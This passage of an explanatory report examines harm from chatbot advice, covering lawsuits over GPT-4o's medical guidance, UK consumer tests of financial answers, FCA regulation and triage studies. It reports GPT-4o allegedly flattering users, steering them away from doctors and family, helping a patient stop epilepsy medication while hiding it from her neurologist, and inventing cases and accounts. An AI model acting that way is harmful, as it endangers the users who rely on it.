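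About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. A neurologist found tingling, reduced feeling and some clumsiness in his left hand. Scans showed no sign of a recent stroke, and his symptoms cleared within an hour after he reached the stroke unit. After two days he went home on different medication.

The phrase "caused by ChatGPT" in the title overstates the chatbot's role. The specialist had called the symptoms harmless before ChatGPT did, and the man didn't follow the specialist's instructions for what to do if they returned. He also ignored ChatGPT's advice to inform his doctor. He was so keen to avoid the emergency department that he might have waited another day anyway. But the chatbot's answer probably did help to keep him at home, since he described it as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and the doctors' explanation as "partly incomprehensible".

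The reply was also a fair answer to the question as he put it. When Saenger and colleagues wrote instead that he had visual disturbances after an ablation and asked whether this could be a stroke, ChatGPT told the user not to delay getting medical care. That was an easier test, since the new question supplied the diagnosis. Their result with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, is more telling because they used the man's original wording. Bard listed tiny blood clots among the possible causes and advised seeing a doctor right away. A chatbot of the same period could thus give a safer answer to the same vague question, although the case report doesn't give the number of times the doctors asked either one.

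### Scott Winters

The lawsuit by Scott Winters, the Florida pastor, involves both false reassurance and harmful advice. The account below is his side's, taken from the complaint his lawyers filed, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*. The complaint quotes many of the messages, but his lawyers chose them.

Winters fell ill in 2022 and saw several doctors, who largely dismissed his symptoms. Two years later he got a diagnosis of bacterial overgrowth in the gut and chronic prostatitis. He began using GPT-4o in June 2024, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. Over the next year he asked it more and more about his health, and uploaded X-rays and lab results.

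The dizzy spells began on 4 June 2025. Four days later, one was so bad that he had to stop in the middle of a sermon. Ambulance staff examined him and said he appeared stable. At home he described the episode to GPT-4o, which told him to take it easy. It then attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and said he was right to stay reclined. On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and had to crawl to the bathroom. Lying on the floor, he sent a photograph showing how far he was from his recliner, and GPT-4o replied with instructions for getting back into it.

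Late that month, according to the complaint, GPT-4o told him his condition would not count as serious until he had at least 8 to 10 more episodes. It said that his "recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future". Hours before the emergency, he mentioned odd twinges and tenderness in his groin. GPT-4o attributed the tenderness to his history of gut and pelvic trouble and said it was "not something dangerous". On the morning of 13 July he called an ambulance with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the hospital found massive clots in both lungs.

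Clots that reach the lungs usually form in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis, and sitting still for weeks makes them more likely. The man had spent five weeks in a recliner, so his tender groin was a good reason to check for a clot. GPT-4o had been advising him to stay in the recliner, so the conversation already included this risk factor.

The cause of the embolism is less clear than the complaint's opening pages suggest. Winters's doctors attributed it to his lack of movement, but they also thought a series of smaller clots might have caused the symptoms he took for dysautonomia. If so, he may already have had clots in early June, before GPT-4o told him to rest. In that case, the recliner advice can't have started the problem, though it may have made it worse. The more important failure would be the false reassurance, because a doctor who found small clots in June could have prescribed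 a blood thinner. If the first dizzy spells had another cause, the case against the recliner advice is stronger. Either version could support a claim, but each would need different medical evidence.

Relatives urged Winters to get medical care, and in June he told GPT-4o that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital. It replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave" and that his path to recovery was "physiologically sound". The day after the embolism, it supported his wish to recover at home instead of entering the rehabilitation programme his doctors recommended. His wife is a registered nurse, and when he said she would make him go, GPT-4o described her advice as pressure that might not be safe for him. OpenAI could argue that he had ample opportunity to follow better advice. His lawyers could answer that he repeatedly told GPT-4o about other people's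 doubts and it kept giving him reasons to dismiss them.

Notes from Winters's treatment in 2025 support part of his account independently of the chat log. He told his hospital doctors that ChatGPT was his main source of medical answers, and one doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. His occupational therapists recorded that he had relied on inaccurate or incomplete information from ChatGPT. Because these notes were written well before the lawsuit, they are good evidence that he relied on the chatbot, though weaker evidence of its exact words.

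In OpenAI's public reply, Drew Pusateri repeated that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. He also told Reuters that blaming chatbots alone could make it harder for people to use tools that help them.

### Bowen Wan

Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer from China who lived in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. She died in February 2026 after stopping lamotrigine, a medicine that prevents seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. Her conversations are better documented than those in the other lawsuits because The New York Times obtained all of them, more than 270,000 messages over three years. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reprints the New York Times article, and 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026) summarises it in Chinese.

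Wan had been on medical leave from Amazon since 2021, at times having several seizures a day. By late 2025, a newer drug had cut them to a few a month, and her doctors were gradually increasing the dose. Then Amazon told her she was losing her job. To stay in the United States, she had to find another by mid-February. She had interviews in English coming up and worried that her medicine was slowing her speech and thinking.

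In January she told GPT-4o that she wanted to take less lamotrigine. It endorsed the idea, drew up a schedule for stopping the drug entirely, and predicted how her speech would improve. Her neurologist told the newspaper he would never have considered taking her off the drug. He considered it malpractice to guide a patient off a medicine that was plainly working.

GPT-4o then gave Wan both harmful advice and false reassurance. As the dose fell, she had trouble reading. Once she was sitting on the sofa with her computer and then found herself in bed, with no memory of the time between. Some of her past seizures had felt like this. GPT-4o said the reading trouble was her brain learning to regulate itself without the drug, and that lapses in awareness were a "low-power mode" before sleep. Near the end, she asked whether she should go back on the medicine and slow down, and GPT-4o told her to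 continue without it.

凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026) reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT also advised her not to mention the plan to her doctor at an appointment on 29 January. The doctor ordered a blood test to check the drug level, and she refused it. According to the parents, ChatGPT approved of the refusal and acknowledged that the test might have revealed unstable levels.

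The local medical examiner gave the cause of Wan's death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The drug level in her blood after death was about a fifth of that needed for treatment, which fits the chat log. Frequent seizures are a major risk factor for this kind of death, so stopping an effective medicine very probably raised her risk. But people who take their medicine as prescribed also die this way, and Wan's epilepsy was severe even with treatment. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death.

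The log contains unusually good evidence of what she might have done with better advice. She already had the idea of reducing the drug when she consulted ChatGPT, and she had a strong motive. But by the newspaper's count she expressed worry about the plan at least 158 times, and near the end she was still asking whether to reverse it, so a different answer could well have changed what she did. There is no comparable evidence for the Swiss patient, who asked once and was glad to be told he could wait.

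Wan wrote in Chinese, and her parents allege that this made ChatGPT less likely to refuse. A tester could check this by asking GPT-4o the same questions in Chinese and English, but OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died.

Pusateri called her death heartbreaking. He said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, asking for missing background and explaining what to do next. Those improvements would address problems much like the ones in her case, but they don't show whether the version she used was acceptably safe.

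### Sam Nelson and David Rosenthal

Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI in May 2026. His mother told CBS News that she knew he used ChatGPT for homework but not that he asked it about drugs (*Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*). Legal Reader reports an allegation that he had those conversations for 18 months.

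PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes a screenshot of ChatGPT's early refusal to answer and the parents' claim that the replies changed after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024. A refusal is only a partial warning, because the user learns that the company doesn't want to discuss the subject but not why the drugs are dangerous. A user who gets a full answer a few months later might reasonably conclude that the question had been safe all along.

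The parents blame a change in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. According to the complaint, the change required the model to "inform, not influence" on subjects including drug use and to avoid sounding judgmental. Such a rule is defensible because a person determined to take drugs is safer with accurate information than with a lecture. But the complaint also alleges that on the day of the overdose ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture and suggested an addition to get the effect their son wanted, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). If that is accurate, GPT-4o broke the rule the parents object to, because it was influencing him.

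Tech Justice Law, which represents the parents, also alleges false reassurance in its press release *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. It says ChatGPT failed to recognise the physical signs that Nelson was dying and did not tell him to seek medical attention. One of the parents' lawyers says ChatGPT never gave even the most basic warning that the mixture could be fatal.

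Alcohol was among the substances that killed Nelson, but the press release doesn't include it among those ChatGPT allegedly recommended, which also raises a question about the cause. A court would want to know whether he told ChatGPT he had been drinking, whether it asked, and whether he would have taken the same drugs without its advice. He was already using drugs, but because he kept asking what was safe, he may have been open to a clear warning.

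OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told CBS News that the version of ChatGPT Nelson used is no longer available. It said the current safeguards are designed to handle harmful requests safely and guide users to real-world help.

Less is known about Rosenthal's case. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, from October 2026, reports that the 39-year-old alleges ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. The timing is consistent with bad advice making him ill, but his mental health may already have been getting worse, which could have led him to use the chatbot more and trust his doctor less. His medical records from before the first conversation would help to distinguish these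 explanations.

The OECD's *AI Misdiagnosis Leads to Patient Harm in China*, a machine-written database entry, attributes hospital stays and worsened illness to chatbot advice. It identifies no patient and later states that no actual harm occurred. The entry is therefore not evidence that wrong advice hurt patients in China, though it may well have.

### How the cautions thinned out

Chatbots reportedly gave Winters, Wan and Nelson more cautious answers early on than later. A test with only one question and one answer could miss this pattern.

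In October 2024, Winters asked why the top of his thigh went numb, and the reply explained when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025, he asked about a prostate blood test. GPT-4o interpreted the result and offered to help with a treatment plan, but did not suggest that he discuss it with a doctor. By March, it was giving him a daily supplement schedule.

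The messages his lawyers quote still include some advice to see a professional, although the lawyers say it eventually disappeared. In June, GPT-4o mentioned discussing his fears of Parkinson's disease with a neurologist. It also said certain medicines might help "with a skilled provider", then told him he could most likely recover without any. It said he was already doing 90 percent of what a specialist clinic would recommend. Mentioning a doctor does little for a patient who has just been told he hardly needs one, so counting the cautions would understate how much they had weakened.

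Conversation length is only one possible reason. Winters's questions became more personal and specific, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times while he was using it. Reuters reported that an April 2025 update made the model so agreeable and flattering that the company reversed it. The reversal came before the June dizzy spells, so that update can't by itself explain the advice to stay in the recliner. In Nelson's case, the alleged change coincided with a new model.

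Wan's log is the best evidence that a conversation can itself make a chatbot less cautious. According to 凤凰网, within several hours of messages about reducing her medicine, GPT-4o went from suggesting she consult a doctor to praising her for making her own decisions. A new model or company policy is unlikely to explain such a fast change. As she pushed back and expressed distrust of doctors, GPT-4o increasingly agreed with her. At one point it told her that doctors' advice often came from a wish to avoid risk and wasn't necessarily best for her.

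During the taper, GPT-4o still sometimes told her to consult a professional or trust her doctor, but it often failed to do so when she described dangerous symptoms. A chatbot could have a respectable overall rate of warnings even if it gave one for a routine question and not for a blackout.

### What the cases have in common

ChatGPT couldn't examine any of these people. The neurologist found signs in the Swiss patient's left hand that a chatbot could have considered only if the patient had noticed them and typed them in. A doctor treating Winters in June could have measured the oxygen in his blood and ordered a scan. But a chatbot can be useful without making a diagnosis if it recognises when someone needs an examination, and double vision after a heart procedure should be enough to show that.

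In the Swiss case, ChatGPT did not ask what the disturbance was like or whether it had happened before, and the answers would have pointed towards a more serious cause. GPT-4o did ask Winters questions, such as whether the prostate results were his own and whether he would like a plan, but it failed to use the information it already had. Asking more questions therefore does not ensure that a model will draw the right conclusion from the answers.

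Several of the answers also matched what the user hoped to hear. The Swiss patient wanted to avoid the emergency department, and Wan wanted to speak fluently in an interview. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, may explain some of these answers, especially the one Wan received. It is an unlikely explanation for the Swiss patient's answer, because he asked only one question and did not mention his real fear in it.

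In most of the cases, the patient had earlier trouble with doctors. Winters felt dismissed, and the Swiss patient couldn't follow his specialist's explanation. Pusateri's complaint that blaming chatbots oversimplifies a bigger problem is partly right here, because patients who had got a clear answer from a doctor might never have asked ChatGPT. It applies less to Wan. Her doctors were reachable, her treatment was working, and her neurologist had been willing to adjust another prescription at her request. ChatGPT suggested that she accept what he prescribed and then decide for herself how little to take.

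These similarities partly reflect how the cases came to light. People sue after a disaster, and reporters prefer a long and intimate conversation to a brief one. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents, so some of the resemblance between those complaints may come from the drafting. The Swiss case, which doctors reported without a lawsuit, involved one short question and no emotional attachment.

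### What the full logs could settle

In its reported statements about Winters, Wan and Nelson, OpenAI doesn't deny that ChatGPT sent the messages in question. That is not an admission, and no court has yet examined the logs.

The alleged advice to wait for 8 to 10 more episodes shows why the complete text is needed. The number comes from the lawyers' paraphrase, while they quote GPT-4o as saying that Winters was "nowhere near the count or depth" that leads to being permanently bedbound. That reply was as dangerous as his lawyers say if he had asked when to go to hospital, but if he had asked how many episodes it takes to become bedbound, it may have been a bad answer to that question rather than an instruction to delay seeing a doctor.

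Nelson's chat log should show what he said he had already taken and whether the alleged recommendation came with a warning. In Winters's case, both sides could count the messages that advised him to see a doctor and read what came right after each one. OpenAI's records might also show which version of GPT-4o produced each reply, which a user's screenshots usually don't.

The logs can't establish when Winters's clots formed or why Wan died on that particular night. Medical experts will need scans and blood results to answer those questions. Outsiders also can no longer put the questions in the logs to GPT-4o in ChatGPT to see how often it would have answered differently. If OpenAI still has the model, a court could allow experts from both sides to test it.

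## Finance and tax: errors that surface months later

Financial losses seldom leave evidence like the blood test that showed what had poisoned the man in Seattle, or the dead sesame that Wu could see the next day. Someone who follows bad tax advice in May may not hear from the tax authority until the following year, and may have deleted the conversation by then.

Investment losses are also hard to trace to a chatbot's advice because prices move for unrelated reasons. Suppose a chatbot suggests a fund, and a user puts in £10,000 and loses 15 percent in a year when the market falls 12 percent. The advice cost him £300 if he would otherwise have bought a fund that tracks the market, but £1,500 plus the lost interest if he would have left the money in a savings account. The transcript is unlikely to show which he would have done.

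Few people report such losses, and chatbot users in Britain have no obvious place to report them. The ombudsman that handles complaints about regulated financial advisers can't take complaints about ChatGPT, so there is no comparable count for chatbots.

Surveys of self-reported losses are an unreliable measure of harm. They miss people who haven't yet noticed a mistake and include some who blame a chatbot for a general fall in the market. Without data on gains as well, they can't show whether users ended up worse off. Accountants who answer on behalf of their clients mostly see the mistakes that clients bring to them. Some sponsors also have an interest in the result, since a company that sells human expertise benefits from a high figure.

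Debt advisers provide some evidence that doesn't depend on users recognising their own mistakes. In *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, advisers described clients who had first asked a general assistant and got incorrect information. The advisers then had to redirect them to a safer course of action. The review doesn't count these cases, and the advisers' accounts would omit people who never went on to see an adviser.

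### The Which? test of 2025

Testing the chatbots directly avoids having to find victims. In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and the AI summaries above Google's search results. The questions covered money, law, health, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a clean browser each time so earlier questions couldn't affect the answers. The Google summaries appeared for only 28 questions, so there were 228 answers in all.

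Which? published the results that November. Its own experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included giving clear warnings. Overall scores ran from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT on 64 percent. These are average marks, not the share of answers that were right, since an answer could also gain or lose marks for its clarity or its warnings.

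When researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the free government service but also to companies that charge high fees. ChatGPT also said that travel insurance was compulsory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, which is untrue for British residents, who don't need a visa.

Some wrong answers could cost people money they never knew they were owed. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that all the tools suggested passengers get compensation for a delayed flight only if the airline is at fault. In fact, an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have avoided the delay. Passengers misled by this advice would not file a claim, and no survey of losses would pick that up.

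### What the ISA mistake would cost

The error that attracted the most attention concerned Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs), which shelter savings and investments from tax. Researchers asked chatbots, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance was actually £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and the last two also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the £25,000 figure and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit.

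Suppose a saver followed that advice in September 2025 by splitting £25,000 between cash ISAs at two banks, both paying 4 percent. Neither bank would know about the other account. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), normally finds the excess in the banks' reports after the tax year ends in April, so she would hear about it in the summer of 2026 at the earliest. The extra £5,000 would lose its tax exemption, and on a year's interest of £200 she would owe £40 at the basic rate or £80 at the higher rate. Many savers would owe nothing, because most taxpayers can earn £500 or £1,000 of interest a year tax-free outside an ISA.

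She would have owed the same tax if she had known the limit and put the £5,000 in an ordinary savings account at the same rate. The harm from the advice would therefore be some correspondence with HMRC and perhaps a penalty for closing a fixed-term account early. The bill could be larger if she had bought shares that rose sharply, but this is still one of the cheaper mistakes a chatbot can make about money.

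It is also small compared with what good advice can be worth. Mills reports that only 9 percent of British consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If a chatbot persuaded someone to move £10,000 from an account paying 1 percent to one paying 4 percent, they would earn an extra £300 a year before tax.

### Older and newer models

The best-known academic comparison tested models that are now outdated. Researchers at two University of Illinois campuses described 21 people's financial situations, such as heavy medical bills or a gambling win, to ChatGPT 3.5 and later to ChatGPT 4.0. Sterling Raskie, a certified financial planner, judged the advice both times. Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) reports that the newer version made fewer arithmetical mistakes and handled the basics of risk better. It still failed to account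 for the fact that lottery winnings are taxable in the United States.

Version 4.0 did worse on one scenario, in which a salesman had secretly added 0.25 percent to his invoices for 25 years and kept $5 million. Version 3.5 described this plainly as illegal, while 4.0 wrote only that it "could be considered embezzlement". The researchers had also changed the prompt, telling 4.0 that its clients praised it for being empathetic and friendly. This may explain the softer answer, and it means the study can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions. In a short trial, ChatGPT 5.0 made even fewer mathematical errors, but the researchers still considered its advice inadequate. They relied on the judgement of one planner, whose profession competes with chatbots.

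Which? ran a newer test of five tools' free versions in 2026. It chose 15 common money questions from search trends, and its specialists marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria. The scores were no higher than in the earlier test, but the two tests used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the tools improved.

| Tool | Overall, 2025 (40 mixed questions) | Overall, 2026 (15 money questions) | Accuracy, 2026 |
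|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google's AI summaries | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |

Perplexity went from first place to joint last, so neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a chatbot. The chatbots did best on questions with settled answers that are easy to find online, such as how older homeowners can draw money from their homes through equity release. They struggled with facts that change. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented an account and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates.

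Copilot and Google's summaries also gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. That month, the rate for a higher-rate taxpayer selling shares rose from 20 to 24 percent, so someone relying on the old rate would expect to pay £2,000 on a taxable gain of £10,000 but would owe £2,400. If they sold in May 2026, the tax would not be due until the end of January 2028. Their tax return should show the correct amount, but by then they might have spent the other £400, and it would be too late to reconsider the sale.

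The most expensive error in the test was probably about travel insurance. Researchers asked about existing medical conditions without saying they were in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who left out treatment from the previous year could fall ill abroad and have the claim refused. The question was vague, but real users often forget to say where they live.

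Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests with web search on gave different results. Google's objection is a good reason not to treat the scores as error rates, especially as Which? sells money guidance and its staff were marking a competitor. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, told Rowe, in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, that the answers would matter even if only one user in 10 or 20 received something similar, but a single set of answers can't show whether the true share is that high.

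Chatbot errors, even frequent ones, do no harm if the user catches them. Kathryn Boyd, who runs a fashion business in Ireland, had to correct ChatGPT at least three times when she asked about her self-employment tax, according to The Guardian's *UK consumers warned over AI chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice* (2025). She knew the subject well and worried about people who would have accepted the same figures.

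### Taxpayers who took a chatbot's arguments to a tribunal

Felicity Harber sold a property and failed to tell HMRC, the UK tax authority, that she owed capital gains tax, which Law Gazette puts at £16,326. HMRC fined her £3,265. She appealed in 2023, arguing that her mental health and her ignorance of the law gave her a reasonable excuse. She submitted summaries of nine earlier decisions. An AI system like ChatGPT had invented all nine, according to Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal*.

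Judge Anne Redston accepted that Harber had not known the cases were fake, but Harber still lost her appeal. Harber said the cases came from "a friend in a solicitor's office", so she may never have used the chatbot herself or seen any warning it displayed.

Bodrul Zzaman used AI to help contest a £2,501 charge that recovers child benefit from people on higher incomes. The tribunal found the AI-assisted arguments unclear or irrelevant and dismissed his appeal, according to The Tax Faculty's *When AI Gets It Wrong*. The article also describes nine case summaries and a capital gains penalty, but these details match Harber's case and were probably included by mistake.

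Both taxpayers were already in dispute with HMRC before the AI material appeared in their cases. The chatbot may have wasted their time and raised their hopes, but it didn't create the original bill. The rulings don't settle what happens to someone who files a wrong tax return because a chatbot gave the wrong rule. That person would still owe the tax. Whether they would also face a penalty is unclear, because British law can spare a taxpayer who took reasonable care, for instance by giving a competent accountant the full facts and following the advice. A tribunal might be less willing to accept that someone took reasonable care if they asked a chatbot that displays a notice telling users to check its answers.

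Neither taxpayer was seeking money from the company behind the chatbot, unlike the passenger who won compensation after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about a refund.

### What the client of a regulated adviser can use

A British financial adviser who recommends an investment has a duty of suitability, which means finding out about the client's finances, aims, experience and ability to bear a loss, and recommending only what fits them. Similar rules cover mortgage and debt advice. A general assistant has no equivalent duty to ask such questions or to make its answer fit the replies. In the 2026 Which? test, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both salary and deposit before estimating how much the researchers could borrow, while Gemini and Google's summaries at first asked only about salary.

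If a financial adviser gives bad advice and won't put it right, the client can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead, up to a limit. The FCA told The Guardian in 2025 that neither body covers advice from general-purpose AI tools. A user might still have a claim under ordinary consumer law, but would have to pursue it without the ombudsman.

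In April 2026 the FCA's researchers described a person getting investment advice from a general assistant and asked 5,026 consumers what protection applied. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that only 40 percent knew there was no formal route to recourse. Mills found that 26 percent trust general assistants for financial advice. Use was highest among people looking for debt advice, 45 percent of whom had used AI. That figure comes from only about 100 respondents, but a mistake could be especially harmful to people already in debt.

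The FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while one built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. A regulated firm also remains responsible for AI it buys from another company. If the same model gave the same bad recommendation in a bank's app and in ChatGPT, only the bank's customer could therefore go to the ombudsman. Some financial firms now offer their services inside ChatGPT, which makes it harder for users to tell which company is responsible.

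Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the regulator's view deserves serious scrutiny. British rules apply to activities, whatever kind of company carries them out. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and a general assistant that has been told a user's age, savings and plans can produce something very similar. In the FCA's favour, the law also depends on whether a company carries on the activity as a business, and the maker of a tool that answers questions about everything from recipes to pensions can argue that it isn't in the business of investment advice. That argument is weaker for a company that invites users to connect their financial accounts.

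Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA examine this boundary within three to six months, then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to change the law or leave things as they are. In October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers, but set no deadline. A disclaimer would only warn users that they have no ombudsman to turn to. Also in October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA could still bring more chatbot advice under the existing rules by changing how it interprets them.

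## How often the advice is wrong, and whether people do better with it

Tests with a fixed set of questions can show how often chatbots give bad advice, which lawsuits and case reports can't. To find out whether chatbots leave people better off, researchers also need to know how people would have managed without one. Most of the careful work on both questions is in medicine, and much of it concerns triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care).

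### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT devoted to medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it over three days that same week with 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They described each of 30 medical situations twice, once with only the patient's symptoms and history and once with findings such as blood tests added. They ran every case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex and whether the case included a friend's opinion of the problem or an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, which produced 960 answers.

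Three physicians on the research team independently used clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was, and their answers agreed closely. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency in half the cases and only one level in the other half, where ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases.

| Right answer | Cases | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
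| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of its 64 answers to emergency cases (52 percent). In 65 percent of its answers to the mildest cases, it recommended more care than the patient needed, usually an appointment, but it never sent any of these patients to an emergency department.

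The 52 percent figure comes from four emergency cases that covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning but played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. The team also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health didn't underrate any of them in 128 answers. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency that was still developing, but poor evidence about what share of all emergencies it would miss.

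Some coverage overstated the error rate. Haxton (2026), in *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk*, wrote that the advice was inaccurate in more than half of the cases, but that was true only of the emergencies and the mildest cases. Across all 960 answers, roughly four in five fell within the range the physicians accepted.

In the cases about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT was erratic in displaying its banner with the number of a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case description included only his symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the description also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger he was in.

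### OpenAI's reply and an attempt to repeat the result

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also said only a limited number of people could use the product at that point, but Ramaswamy and colleagues had written that it had reached millions.

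The complaint about the format has merit. The researchers' prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic version of each of the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in several formats.

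With the original prompt, 17 percent of the six models' answers to emergency cases understated the urgency. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply freely, the figure rose to 50 percent. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter, it was 21 percent. The format had the opposite effect in a different asthma case, which the researchers wrote themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies but never when it had to pick a letter.

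The 50 percent result is weaker evidence against OpenAI's argument than it looks, even though free replies are closer to normal use. Every free reply that counted as too low included advice to get care the same day, and many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. The scale had no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the judges put these replies in the lower level. A doctor who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 replies as safe, and didn't agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

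One doctor's view of 23 replies can't establish that the advice is safe, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested ChatGPT Health itself. An earlier version of their paper also argued that more natural conversation would improve the models' performance, but the larger test didn't support that claim. Their evidence does show that a different answer format could have made the 52 percent figure much higher or lower, even if the underlying advice had been much the same.

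Both teams sent a single message and graded the first reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real patients to get worse results than their tidy test cases did, because patients leave out symptoms, but OpenAI expects better results, because the chatbot can ask for what is missing. Finding out which is right requires observing ordinary people as they use a chatbot.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being at home with the symptoms described. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

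The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

When given the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time. Among people using the same models, no more than 34.5 percent of any group named a relevant condition, and no more than 44.2 percent chose the right level of care.

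The control group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users. Its odds of naming a condition that might be the cause were 1.76 times as high, which implies that nearly half of the control group named one, compared with about a third of the chatbot users. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

#### Where the information was lost

Some users didn't give the model all the information it needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations on average, compared with 95 percent of the time when they had the whole scenario. The researchers reviewed 30 conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later, sometimes in answer to a question from the model. Other users narrowed the discussion with questions such as whether stress could be the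 cause.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice a chatbot gave. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Andrew Bean told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the person who got the correct advice had described "the worst headache I've ever had". Doctors listen for that phrase, but someone with a headache has no reason to know it matters.

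Even more information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations but in only about a third of the final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were right. People listed an average of 1.3, of which 39 percent were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

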